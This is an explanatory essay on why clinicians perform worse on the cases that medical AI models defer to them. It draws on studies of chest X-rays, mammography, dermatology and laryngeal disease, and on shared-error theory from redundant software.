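# Why clinicians perform worse on the cases that medical AI defers

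## What happens when a medical AI defers a case, and what is assumed about the clinician?

Deferral divides diagnostic work between an AI model and a clinician. The model reads every case first. If its confidence is high, its answer stands and no one else needs to review the case. If its confidence is low, it gives no decision and a clinician decides the case. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) presents this as a safety measure in which the AI works alone on most cases and a human expert takes the uncertain ones.

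The other motive is to save labour. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging in Britain, which has roughly 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The company Oxipit already holds a European CE mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a human reader. British radiation rules still require a human to sign each report, so hospitals there cannot legally use the software this way.

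### One chest X-ray

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from the University of Michigan. The task was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a critical illness that appears on X-rays as cloudy areas in both lungs. The study used 414 X-rays from 115 patients with acute respiratory failure.

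A neural network turns each film into a number. A calibration step, which the researchers fitted on separate films, then adjusts that number so that it behaves like a probability between 0 and 1. The AI records "no ARDS" if the result is below 0.357 and "ARDS" if it is 0.643 or above. A film that scores 0.48 falls between these thresholds, so the AI records nothing and a physician reads the film.

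The thresholds look oddly precise because the researchers derived them from the physicians' rating form. Physicians graded each film from 1 to 8, where 4 and 5 meant real doubt. The researchers rescaled the AI's score to the same range and deferred the cases that fell in the doubtful middle.

The deferral rule determines which cases the AI passes on. The deferral rate, *d*, is the share of all cases passed on, and coverage, 1 − *d*, is the share the AI decides itself. In Michigan, the deferral rate was 20.8% and coverage was 79.2%. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more films to the physician.

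Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, also used two thresholds on a score from 0 to 1, but tuned them on a separate set of mammograms to get the balance they wanted between cancers found and healthy women cleared. Depending on the threshold settings, the AI correctly cleared 44.5% to 73.8% of normal exams at two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

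Software that reports only normal chest X-rays needs just one threshold, since every film that is not clearly normal goes to a radiologist. Makers have to set that threshold cautiously. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which the AI caught more than 99% of abnormal films but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, so many normal films would still reach the radiologist. Other deferral rules are trained on records of when the AI and the clinicians were right.

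### Combined accuracy

To say how well such an arrangement performs, one needs the accuracy of both parties on three sets of cases: all of them, those the AI keeps and those it defers. Write *m* for the AI (the model) and *h* for the clinician (the human). These are the Michigan figures:

| | All films | Films the AI kept | Films the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | m_all = 0.847 | m_kept ≈ 0.913 | m_def = 0.596 |
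| Physicians | h_all = 0.808 | h_kept ≈ 0.837 | h_def = 0.698 |

Farzaneh and colleagues reported the first and last columns. The middle column can be calculated from them, because accuracy on all films is the weighted average of the accuracies in the other two columns.

The AI decides the kept cases and the clinician decides the deferred ones, so

combined accuracy = (1 − d) × m_kept + d × h_def

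With the Michigan numbers, this is 0.792 × 0.913 + 0.208 × 0.698, or about 0.868. The published figure is 0.869, and the difference presumably comes from rounding and from averaging over nine physicians who read different numbers of films.

Subtracting each party's own accuracy from the formula gives the gain over the AI alone, d × (h_def − m_def), and the gain over the clinician alone, (1 − d) × (m_kept − h_kept). Complementarity means that the arrangement beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone, so both gains must be positive. This requires the clinician to be more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases and less accurate on the kept ones. The clinician's overall accuracy, h_all, appears in neither expression.

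An AI can therefore be less accurate than a clinician overall and still improve the combined result. In the mammography study by Leibig and colleagues, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers at the two outside sites, while a single radiologist found 87.2%. In a simulation where the AI deferred some cases to the radiologist, the two together found 89.8% and also correctly cleared a larger share of healthy women.

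### Three ways to fill in the clinician

Anyone with a set of labelled images can measure the AI's side of the formula. Measuring h_def is harder because clinicians have to read the cases that the AI defers. Most public image collections do not include such readings, so researchers have to use a substitute for h_def.

The easiest substitute for clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases is their overall average, which requires only one published figure. Using it relies on the average-accuracy assumption, that clinicians are as accurate on deferred cases as on all cases. In Michigan, this would mean using 0.808 when the physicians scored 0.698 on deferred cases, which would inflate the combined accuracy by about two percentage points. The average doesn't account for which cases the AI defers, and a deferral rule is designed to select an unusual set of cases.

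A second approach is to simulate the clinician. The researcher flips each image's correct label with a fixed probability, chosen to give the simulated reader the desired accuracy. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, call simulated readers the current standard in research on learning to defer.

A recent benchmark in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) builds the average-accuracy assumption into its data. Its simulated clinician is 95% accurate on two large chest X-ray collections and 98% accurate on a collection of skin images. On mammograms, accuracy is 92% for women up to 55 and 98% for older women. Within each of these groups errors are random, so the clinician is as likely to misread an obvious case as a difficult one. Apart from chance, h_def therefore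 equals h_all whichever cases the deferral rule selects (on the mammograms, this holds within each age group). Zhang and colleagues describe the random errors as a simplification for comparing methods, and warn against reading it as a claim that clinicians' errors are independent of case difficulty.

A more elaborate simulation, in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), models fatigue by making the artificial expert less accurate as the working week goes on. The deferral rule learns to send it fewer chest X-rays as its accuracy falls. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) made a much cruder assumption in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. They reported an overall score that assumes every deferred patient receives the correct diagnosis, which sets h_def to 1. They also treated the penalty for deferring a patient as constant because,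 they explained, few public datasets had diagnoses from several experts for each patient.

The third approach uses recorded unaided reads. Clinicians read all the cases without any AI output, and the researcher later looks up their answers on the ones the AI would have deferred. Those answers already reflect any difficulty people have with the cases. Farzaneh and colleagues obtained 0.698 this way, and Leibig and colleagues used the same approach with decisions that radiologists had recorded during routine screening.

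Sun and colleagues provide a rough comparison of random errors with recorded ones. On 324 chest X-rays with recorded radiologist reads and real AI output, ordinary learning to defer reached an accuracy of 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. On two larger collections, they kept the human labels but simulated the AI by flipping correct answers at random. There the same approach reached 95.0% and 95.3%, ahead of both the AI and the human reader, which fits the idea that random errors are easy for the other party to correct. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the collections also differ greatly in size, the researchers suspect that 324 images were too few to train on, and a variant that could also show the radiologist the AI's reading reached 97.5% on the small collection.

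Recorded reads are also limited because they show what clinicians did without AI, and clinicians who have just learned that the AI declined to answer may behave differently. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out that simulations of this kind, including the Michigan study, rely on the assumption that clinicians behave the same way in both situations. They tested that assumption on 259 clinicians.

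Deferral also changes the working day. Nash and colleagues warn that once the normal films are gone, radiologists may face a list with far more complex or subtle cases, become more tired and more prone to error, and lose their feel for what a normal film looks like. Reads recorded on an ordinary mixed list don't reflect these effects.

The choice of cases can also hide errors. The mammography data included only cancers that screening had found, so they could not be used to measure how often the AI and the radiologists overlook the same tumour.

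Even so, recorded reads are clearly the best of the three. They don't show how clinicians' behaviour changes, but the other two have the same limitation and also ignore how difficult the cases are.

### Why the clinician drops out of the measurements

The average-accuracy assumption survives partly because the usual measures do not include the clinician's performance. Deferral grew out of selective prediction, a branch of machine learning in which a model may decline to answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary of selective prediction. A model makes predictions, a scoring function assigns a confidence to each, and a threshold determines which ones to reject. The main measure, selective risk, is the error rate among the accepted predictions (1 − m_kept in the notation used here)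 and excludes the rejected cases.

Traub and colleagues criticised this measure for other reasons and proposed a replacement, the number of errors on accepted cases divided by the number of all cases, or (1 − d) × (1 − m_kept). A rejected case still adds no errors, so reading the result as a whole clinic's error rate assumes that the clinician is never wrong. The replacement does suit its intended purpose, which is to count the errors a model makes without warning.

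Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested two AI systems for cervical screening on 917 images of single cells. The two were about equally accurate, but one was much better at ranking its own errors. It could keep 72.8% of the images before making its first mistake, against 18.3% for the other. This helps a system meant to refer its doubtful cases, but the study did not model the cytologist, the specialist who would receive them.

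In the published results, the better-ranking system made 25 errors, all among the roughly 250 images it would refer at that setting, so its own accuracy on those images is about 90%. The cytologist would have to be more accurate than that on the same images to raise the combined accuracy, and would lower it if less accurate. The cytologist's average accuracy over all 917 images is not enough to determine which would happen.

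### Constant loss

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" and compared the approach with an older one, rejection learning. In rejection learning, training minimises the sum of the model's loss (penalty for error) on the cases it keeps and a fixed penalty, γ, for each case it rejects. Learning to defer replaces γ with the loss of the person who decides the case, plus an optional fixed penalty, c, for passing it on.

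They then showed that the two approaches coincide when the decision-maker has the same loss, α, on every case. Each deferred case then adds α + c to the total, so setting γ = α + c makes the two totals identical. Rejecting cases at a fixed cost therefore amounts to assuming a decision-maker with constant loss. The average-accuracy assumption is the same idea in terms of expected error, since it gives every deferred case the same chance of a mistake, 1 − h_all. If the clinician is equally likely to err on every case, a deferral rule can use the model's confidence alone.

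Real decision-makers do not have the same expected loss on every case, as Madras and colleagues showed with an example from dermatology. A model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the kind that lacks pigment, so it defers any case that might be of that kind. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. For a disease the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. The doctor may also be able to order tests whose results the model never receives. Assuming a constant loss can therefore understate the clinician's errors on some cases and overstate them on others.

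The paper's experiments could not show how large these differences are among practising doctors. Data on real decisions were hard to obtain, so the experiments used partly artificial decision-makers and imitated human inconsistency by adding noise to the decisions about some groups of people.

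## Why are cases that are hard for the AI often hard for clinicians too?

If a disease has left no trace on an X-ray, neither an AI model nor a clinician will find it there. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian screening programme, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next visit is due. Three radiologists re-examined the original mammograms, knowing where each tumour was later found. The tumour was obvious in 8 cases, but in 19 they saw nothing at the site that would have justified calling the woman back.

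The researchers also ran an AI model on these images. It marked the right place in 5 of the 8 obvious cases, 10 of the 19 with faint or unspecific signs, and only 1 of the 19 with nothing to act on. The original readers probably missed the obvious cancers through lapses, which any second reader has a fair chance of catching. Doctors diagnosed 17 of the 19 cancers in the last group more than a year after the screening, so some of those tumours may have been tiny or absent when the images were taken.

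### Sources of shared difficulty

Chest X-rays also have blind spots because they flatten a three-dimensional body into two dimensions, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024). The heart's shadow can hide a small tumour behind the heart from both the clinician and the AI.

Other findings are easy to see, but their cause is hard to identify. The cloudy lungs that suggest ARDS, the condition in the Michigan study, also appear when heart failure causes fluid to build up in the lungs. On mammograms, tiny calcium deposits (calcifications) can come from an early cancer or from harmless changes. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of mammograms with high AI risk scores, found that calcifications were the most common feature in those without cancer. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour or look like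 one, which the review describes as a problem for both radiologists and AI models.

A poor image makes a case harder for both the model and the radiologist. A patient too breathless to inhale fully produces a film with small, crowded lungs, on which normal blood vessels can look like pneumonia. Sometimes the image is clear but doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis. A shadow on the lung could be a new tumour or the scar of an old infection, and an earlier X-ray would show which. If the earlier films are at another hospital, neither the radiologist nor the model can distinguish the two.

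Definitions can also create hard cases by dividing a continuous quantity into classes. Kernbach, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, trained a model to predict how much of an aggressive brain tumour a surgeon would remove. "Gross-total" removal leaves no tumour visible on the scan afterwards, "near-total" leaves less than 10% of it, and "subtotal" leaves more than 10%. Two patients with 9% and 11% of the tumour left fall into different classes after nearly identical operations.

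The model did worst on the middle class, near-total removal. On patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data, it scored 0.59 for that class, against 0.69 for subtotal and 0.75 for gross-total removal, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Kernbach and colleagues then picked out the five correct and the five incorrect predictions with the lowest confidence. A human expert was wrong on four of the five in each group. With only ten hand-picked cases and one expert, this illustrates the idea more than it tests it. The expert also tended to be wrong on the model's five most confident errors, which a deferral rule based on confidence would not have sent to a person.

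Training can produce confident shared errors like these. The labels for training images often come from clinicians reading those same images. If radiologists routinely overlook a certain kind of faint fracture, they label those films normal, and the model learns to do the same. Labels based on biopsies or later diagnoses avoid this problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) raises a similar concern about large language models, which may absorb clinicians' misleading rules of thumb from the medical text they learn from. It also cautions that although clinicians and language models both show "anchoring", or sticking to a first impression, they may do so on different patients.

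### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a model gives an image a 50% chance of showing cancer. One possible reason is that its training data contained a thousand very similar images, half of which turned out to be cancer. In that case, the image doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it shows cancer, and a thousand more examples wouldn't change the estimate. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the training data contained hardly any similar images. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it.

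Aleatoric uncertainty limits how accurate anyone can be, whether clinician or AI. If 70% of patients whose images have a certain appearance have the disease, even a highly skilled reader with only the image can't expect to do better than answering "disease" every time, which is wrong for 30% of them. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, depends on a particular model and its training data, so there is no particular reason to expect a clinician who learned from other patients and from textbooks to share it.

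This is why only aleatoric uncertainty should make a case as hard for clinicians as it is for the AI, but there are exceptions in both directions. Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the information available, so a case that is ambiguous to the AI is probably less ambiguous to a clinician who can look up the patient's history or order a blood test. Conversely, a disease that is rare in the training data is often rare in the clinic, so clinicians may lack experience of it too. In the melanoma example from Madras and colleagues, the doctor was even worse than the model at recognising melanomas without pigment.

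A single confidence score can't show whether the case is ambiguous or the training data left the question open. One common way to tell is to train several models on the same task and compare their predictions. If every model gives a probability of 50%, the case looks ambiguous. If half give 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree with fairly high confidence, which suggests that the training data left the question open.

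Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and an even chance carries 1 bit. In the second situation, each model alone has only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The remaining 0.71 bits come from the disagreement between models and count as epistemic. This split is rough, because models trained on the same images can agree and all be wrong.

### Cases that are hard only for the AI

Some deferred cases should be easy for a person, such as images from a scanner unfamiliar to the AI. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) used two published models that other researchers had trained on images from Siemens and Hologic machines. The Australian screening programme they were studying also used machines from Fuji, Sectra, GE and Philips, so they had to train the models further on local images first. Radiologists in that programme already read such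 images routinely.

Artefacts, which are marks on an image that don't come from the patient's body, can have the same effect. A radiologist immediately recognises a monitoring wire lying across the chest, but a model whose training images rarely included one may produce a middling score and defer the film.

Clinicians described something similar in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025). Their two English hospitals had tried software that interprets stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart under strain. The software rejected scans it could not process, including some that staff thought were good. Rejection seemed more likely when staff had used contrast agent to make the pictures clearer. Clinicians said they could read many of the rejected scans. They also knew the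 patient's history and had watched the patient during the test, while the software had only images and measurements.

This evidence comes from interviews with 16 clinicians about their own skill, and nobody measured their accuracy on the rejected scans. Staff also said that the software performed worst on patients with complex conditions, and some of those patients' scans may well have been harder for people to read too.

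A little evidence suggests that humans and AI miss different cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) covered 95 cancers, of which the AI missed 8 and at least one human first reader missed 15. Four of the 15 appeared as an asymmetry or a patch of increased density, while the AI's 8 were seven masses and one distortion of the tissue. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

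### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Some proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

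Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is too optimistic. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently. But inputs vary in difficulty, and once the first program has failed, the input is more likely to be a hard one. The second program is then more likely to fail too, even if the programmers never talked to each other and made different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent overall only if every input that can occur is equally hard.

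*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the output with that of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

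Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time. The paper's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but produces errors on a computer with limited precision. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task had been hardest. The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software. It does show that people working separately can still make mistakes on the same parts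 of a task.

### The shared-error rate

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same pool of programmers, so an input that was hard for one was equally hard for the others. A clinician and an AI are less alike than those programs. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi's *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003) applied the idea to a person and a computer that both look for cancer on mammograms.

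Let e_m(x) be the probability that the AI errs on case x, and e_h(x) the probability that the clinician does. If the two read the case separately, the probability that both err is e_m(x) × e_h(x). The shared-error rate is the average of this product over all cases.

The average of a product is generally different from the product of the averages, and covariance is the name for the difference. To see this, take how far e_m(x) lies from its own average, multiply by how far e_h(x) lies from its own, and average the result over all cases. That is the definition of covariance. Multiplying it out leaves the average of e_m(x) × e_h(x) minus the product of the two average error rates, which are 1 − m_all and 1 − h_all in the notation used earlier. Therefore

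shared-error rate = (1 − m_all) × (1 − h_all) + cov(e_m, e_h)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for the clinician too, which is called correlated difficulty. If difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, the covariance is zero and the simple product is correct.

An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Share of cases | AI errs | Clinician errs | Both err |
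|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard cases | 20% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| All cases | 100% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 1.83% |

If the errors were independent, multiplying the two average error rates (7.6% × 7.6%) would give the rate of shared errors, 0.58% of cases. The true rate is 1.83%, about three times as high, and the covariance accounts for the difference of 1.25 percentage points.

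The formula also gives the clinician's expected error rate on cases the AI gets wrong. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) calculates this as the second reader's average error plus the covariance divided by the first reader's average error. In the example, that is 7.6% + 16.5%, or about 24%. If the AI instead deferred exactly the hard cases, h_def would be 70%, compared with an h_all of 92.4%. Clinicians' accuracy can therefore fall a long way without anything unusual happening, though the example doesn't show how far it falls in real studies.

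If the clinician's hard cases were instead a different 20% from the AI's, both averages would stay at 7.6%, but the shared-error rate would drop to 0.26%, less than half of what independence predicts, because the covariance would be negative. The clinician would be right on 98% of the cases that the AI finds hard. Littlewood and Miller showed that doing better than independence is possible in theory. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe it as the ideal, with each system especially unlikely to fail where the other is most likely to. Strigini and colleagues concluded that, in mammography, an algorithm that is especially good at the cancers radiologists find hardest could be very useful even if it is much worse on most of the others.

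The table treats all the hard cases as equally hard, but in practice some are harder than others. If the AI's errors and the clinician's errors both fall on the hardest of these cases, the true overlap is larger than the table shows.

The derivation also requires the two readers to assess each case separately. If one knows the other's answer, their errors can become linked even on a single case. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

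The mix of cases also matters. Strigini and colleagues used made-up but realistic figures for a radiologist who uses a computer aid. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the radiologist missed 23.5% of all cancers. In everyday practice, where they assumed 10% were difficult, a radiologist with the same skill missed 18.9%. The overlap between cases that are hard for the AI and cases that are hard for clinicians, measured at one hospital, may therefore not hold at another.

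For real readers, the covariance is probably usually positive but well below its maximum. Jiang and colleagues had radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 729 women with cancer, and found that two readers had missed a visible tumour in about a quarter of them. One AI model detected 83.0% of these missed cancers, compared with 89.5% of the cancers that screening had detected. The other model detected 79.8% and 87.3%, respectively. Both models also did worse on tumours whose position two experienced radiologists had marked differently.

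The cancers that two radiologists had missed were also harder for the AI, but it still detected about four in five of them. The study included no known interval cancers, which are among the most likely to be missed by both radiologists and AI, so the true overlap may be larger. Outside imaging, Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from the language models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other.

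### When the reference standard is wrong

All these error rates depend on knowing the right answer, which is least certain on the ambiguous cases. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their test would have missed any fault shared by all 27 programs and the trusted 28th, because every program would have agreed. In medicine the reference standard is often a panel of clinicians looking at the same image, so shared blind spots are a more serious possibility.

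Errors in the reference standard can raise or lower measured error rates. Suppose the reference is wrong at random on 20% of the hard cases in the invented example, where the diagnosis is yes or no. A reader who is right 70% of the time is then marked wrong on 14% of the cases despite being right. The reader also gets credit for mistakes that match the faulty reference, which leaves 24 of the original 30 percentage points of error. Measured error is therefore 38%, and measured accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. This happens to both the AI and the clinician. Their measured shared-error rate on these cases rises from 9% to 17%, mainly because they look wrong together whenever both are right and the reference is wrong.

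If the reference standard contains the same mistakes that the clinician and the AI make, their measured error rates will be too low. Suppose each gets 30% of hard cases wrong, both are wrong on the same 9%, and the reference standard is also wrong on exactly that 9%. Each one's measured error rate then falls to 21%, and the study finds no cases that both got wrong.

Later diagnosis is one of the few ways to find such cases. Moshina and colleagues knew about their 19 invisible cancers only because the women fell ill or had further tests. If a panel's reading of the original mammograms had been the reference standard, those images would probably have counted as normal, and a reader who cleared them would have been marked correct.

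Follow-up is also biased if the clinician decides who gets it. One of the cardiac clinicians whom Baillie and colleagues interviewed called clinicians "the gold standard", and in that trial their readings determined treatment. When they saw disease that the software had missed, they sent the patient for further tests, which in several cases proved them right. Another clinician said there had been no case of the software finding disease that clinicians had missed. But patients whom the software flagged and the clinician cleared were less likely to have the test that could have proved the software right, and patients whom both cleared were even less likely to be tested.

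Excluding images that a panel disagrees on makes the reference standard cleaner, but it also removes many of the cases an AI would defer.

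## How much does clinicians' accuracy fall on deferred cases?

Measuring the fall in accuracy directly requires clinicians' unaided readings of cases for which the AI's confidence was also recorded, and such data are scarce. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to test learning to defer on real human readings of medical data.

Indirect evidence is easier to find. Some reader studies report clinicians' accuracy on the cases an AI got wrong, and others report an AI's accuracy on the cases clinicians got wrong. These figures show how often clinicians and AI err on the same cases. They don't give h_def, because the AI would have been right about many of the cases it defers (60% of them in Michigan).

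### The Michigan physicians

The most direct measurement comes from the 2023 study by Farzaneh and colleagues, in which nine physicians read a set of 414 chest X-rays. The nine were a radiologist, five senior specialists in lung disease and intensive care, and three doctors still training in that field. At least six of them read each X-ray, and each physician read between 123 and 414. The physicians could consult other clinical information about the patient, whereas the AI had only the X-ray.

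The reference standard was the physicians' own majority view. When scoring each physician, the researchers left that physician's reading out of the majority, because including it would inflate the score. They scored the AI against the same nine sets of majority answers.

Physicians' accuracy was 69.8% on the deferred films, 11 percentage points lower than on all films and about 14 points lower than on the films the AI kept. The AI's accuracy fell more than twice as much.

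Only about 86 films were deferred, and many patients contributed several films to the study. The 95% confidence interval for physicians' accuracy is 62.3% to 76.7% on deferred films and 76.7% to 85.0% on all films. Accuracy therefore probably falls on deferred films, but the fall could be much smaller or larger than 11 points.

Part of the fall may come from the mix of films. Only 88 of the 414 films showed ARDS, and physicians were right more often on films without it (83.8%) than on films with it (72.7%). The deferred films, which have middling scores, presumably include a larger share with ARDS. If half of them had it, and neither kind of film was harder than usual, physicians would score about 78% on the deferred films. That would explain about a quarter of the fall. Errors that come from the mix still matter as much to a hospital as any others.

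The reference standard is a bigger worry, because the majority view is probably least reliable on films that are ambiguous to the AI. If one in ten labels on the deferred films were wrong at random, physicians who were actually right on 75% of them would score about 70%. But if physicians made the same mistakes as the majority, those mistakes would be marked correct, which would hide part of the fall in accuracy. Farzaneh and colleagues had no independent standard, such as a CT scan, to separate these effects.

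### Disagreement and doubt

Farzaneh and colleagues also classed a film as difficult if at least two of the other physicians disagreed with the majority, which was true of a quarter of the films. Physicians scored 84.4% on the remaining films and 70.2% on the difficult ones, while the AI scored 89.9% and 67.8%.

The definition produces much of the physicians' drop, so the drop is weaker as a second confirmation than it looks. If eight colleagues split six to two over a film, a physician who votes like a randomly chosen colleague will match the majority 75% of the time. After a five-to-three split, the figure is 63%. A score of about 70% is roughly what disagreement alone would produce. The AI's drop of 22 points is more informative because its answers were not counted in the votes, although it too was scored against the least reliable labels.

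A third comparison, between physicians' doubts and the AI's, seems to suggest the opposite. In their confidence ratings, physicians reported real doubt about 5.6% of the films on average, while the AI was unsure about 20.8%. If their doubts were unrelated, they would overlap on about 1.2% of films (5.6% × 20.8%). The actual overlap was 1.7%, or about seven films instead of the expected five, which is far too few films to distinguish the result from chance. Farzaneh and colleagues took the small overlap as evidence that physicians and AI complement each other.

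Physicians' doubt was a poor guide to their errors. They reported serious doubt on only about 8% of the deferred films (1.7% out of 20.8%) but got 30% of them wrong, so at least seven in ten of those errors must have been on films they did not seriously doubt. Farzaneh and colleagues found that physicians were worse than the AI at recognising when they should be uncertain, and traced this mostly to a few individuals. A hospital that only asked its physicians which deferred films they found difficult would have missed most of the errors.

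Physicians scored 62.6% on the few films they doubted. The AI scored 79.4% on those films, only about five points below its overall accuracy.

### The least confident brain tumour predictions

The other direct evidence is much more limited, consisting of ten low-confidence predictions from the 2025 glioblastoma study by Kernbach and colleagues. The expert was wrong on eight of them. The reference standard is a strength because it came from scans after the operation and didn't depend on anyone's earlier opinion of the case.

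The comparison lacks a good baseline. The closest is the expert's overall accuracy of 0.53 in the same study's separate test on ten new patients. The difference between two right out of ten and roughly five out of ten could easily be chance.

Most of the model's correct low-confidence predictions were for near-total removal, the middle class. In the separate test, the expert's accuracy was 0.33 for that class and 0.89 for subtotal removal. A deferral rule for this model would probably send the expert many patients from the class the expert forecasts worst. The expert's accuracy would therefore probably fall on deferred cases, as in Michigan, but the size of the fall is unknown.

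### Cases the AI gets wrong

Clinicians usually form a first impression of why a patient is hoarse before examining the larynx with a camera. In a larger study from November 2026, *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues trained a language model to do the same from audio recordings and patient information. The model chose among seven categories, including benign growths, cancer or its precursors, and a healthy larynx. Thirty-two clinicians first categorised 25 patients each without AI, using the same recordings and information.

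These 800 unaided reads covered 192 patients. Clinicians were right 55.2% of the time when the model was right about the patient and 38.6% when it was wrong. The reference standard came mainly from the camera examination, with tissue tests for cancers and precancerous lesions. Neither the clinicians nor the model had access to those results, so this study largely avoids the circularity of the Michigan one.

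We can calculate the shared-error rate from the published counts. Weighted by reads, the model was wrong 33.0% of the time and the clinicians 50.3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 16.6% of reads. Both were wrong on 162 of the 800 reads, or 20.3%, so the covariance was 3.7 percentage points. Shared errors were about a fifth more common than they would be if errors were independent, a much weaker link than the threefold excess in the previous section's invented example.

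In 75 of the 162 shared errors (46%), the clinician and the model chose the same wrong category. If each of the six wrong categories were equally likely to be picked, they would match by chance about 17% of the time. The actual chance rate is somewhat higher because common diagnoses are guessed more often, but 46% still suggests that some voices lead clinicians and the model to the same wrong disease.

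An earlier X-ray study found a similar gap, but its data are weaker. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose chest X-rays with and without different kinds of AI help. Without help, the physicians were right on 45% of the images that the AI had classified correctly (confidence interval 33% to 58%) and on 24% of those it had got wrong (10% to 39%). These intervals overlap. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on a third of them, so the second figure comes from only about eight images. They suggested that the images the AI got wrong might simply be harder.

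The widest gap comes from dermatology. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of image-recognition network on a public collection of magnified skin images. They tested each image only on networks that had not trained on it. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, all five would have misclassified about three of the same images at most.

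Networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes for reasons that don't affect people. The researchers therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of these hard images and 80 control images that all five networks had classified correctly. They removed poor-quality images from the hard group and any image without a usable majority diagnosis, then compared the dermatologists' majority diagnosis with the label. The majority was right for 45 of 152 hard images (29.6%) and 49 of 74 control images (66.2%). The dermatologists recognised 31 of 58 melanomas in the hard group and 9 of 10 in the control group.

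The mix of diseases doesn't account for the gap. The hard group contained more melanomas and fewer of the easily recognised lesions of blood vessels, but if the dermatologists had kept their control-group accuracy for each disease, they would still have been right on about 70% of it. Wrong labels are also an unlikely explanation. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the hard images, and tissue tests had confirmed 245 of those labels.

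Still, 37 points is not an estimate of the fall under deferral, because the study compared only images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right. Many deferred cases would lie between those extremes. The study also removed hard images that the dermatologists considered too poor in quality. A clinic's AI might well defer such images, although a doctor with the patient in the room could take better ones.

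### Confident errors

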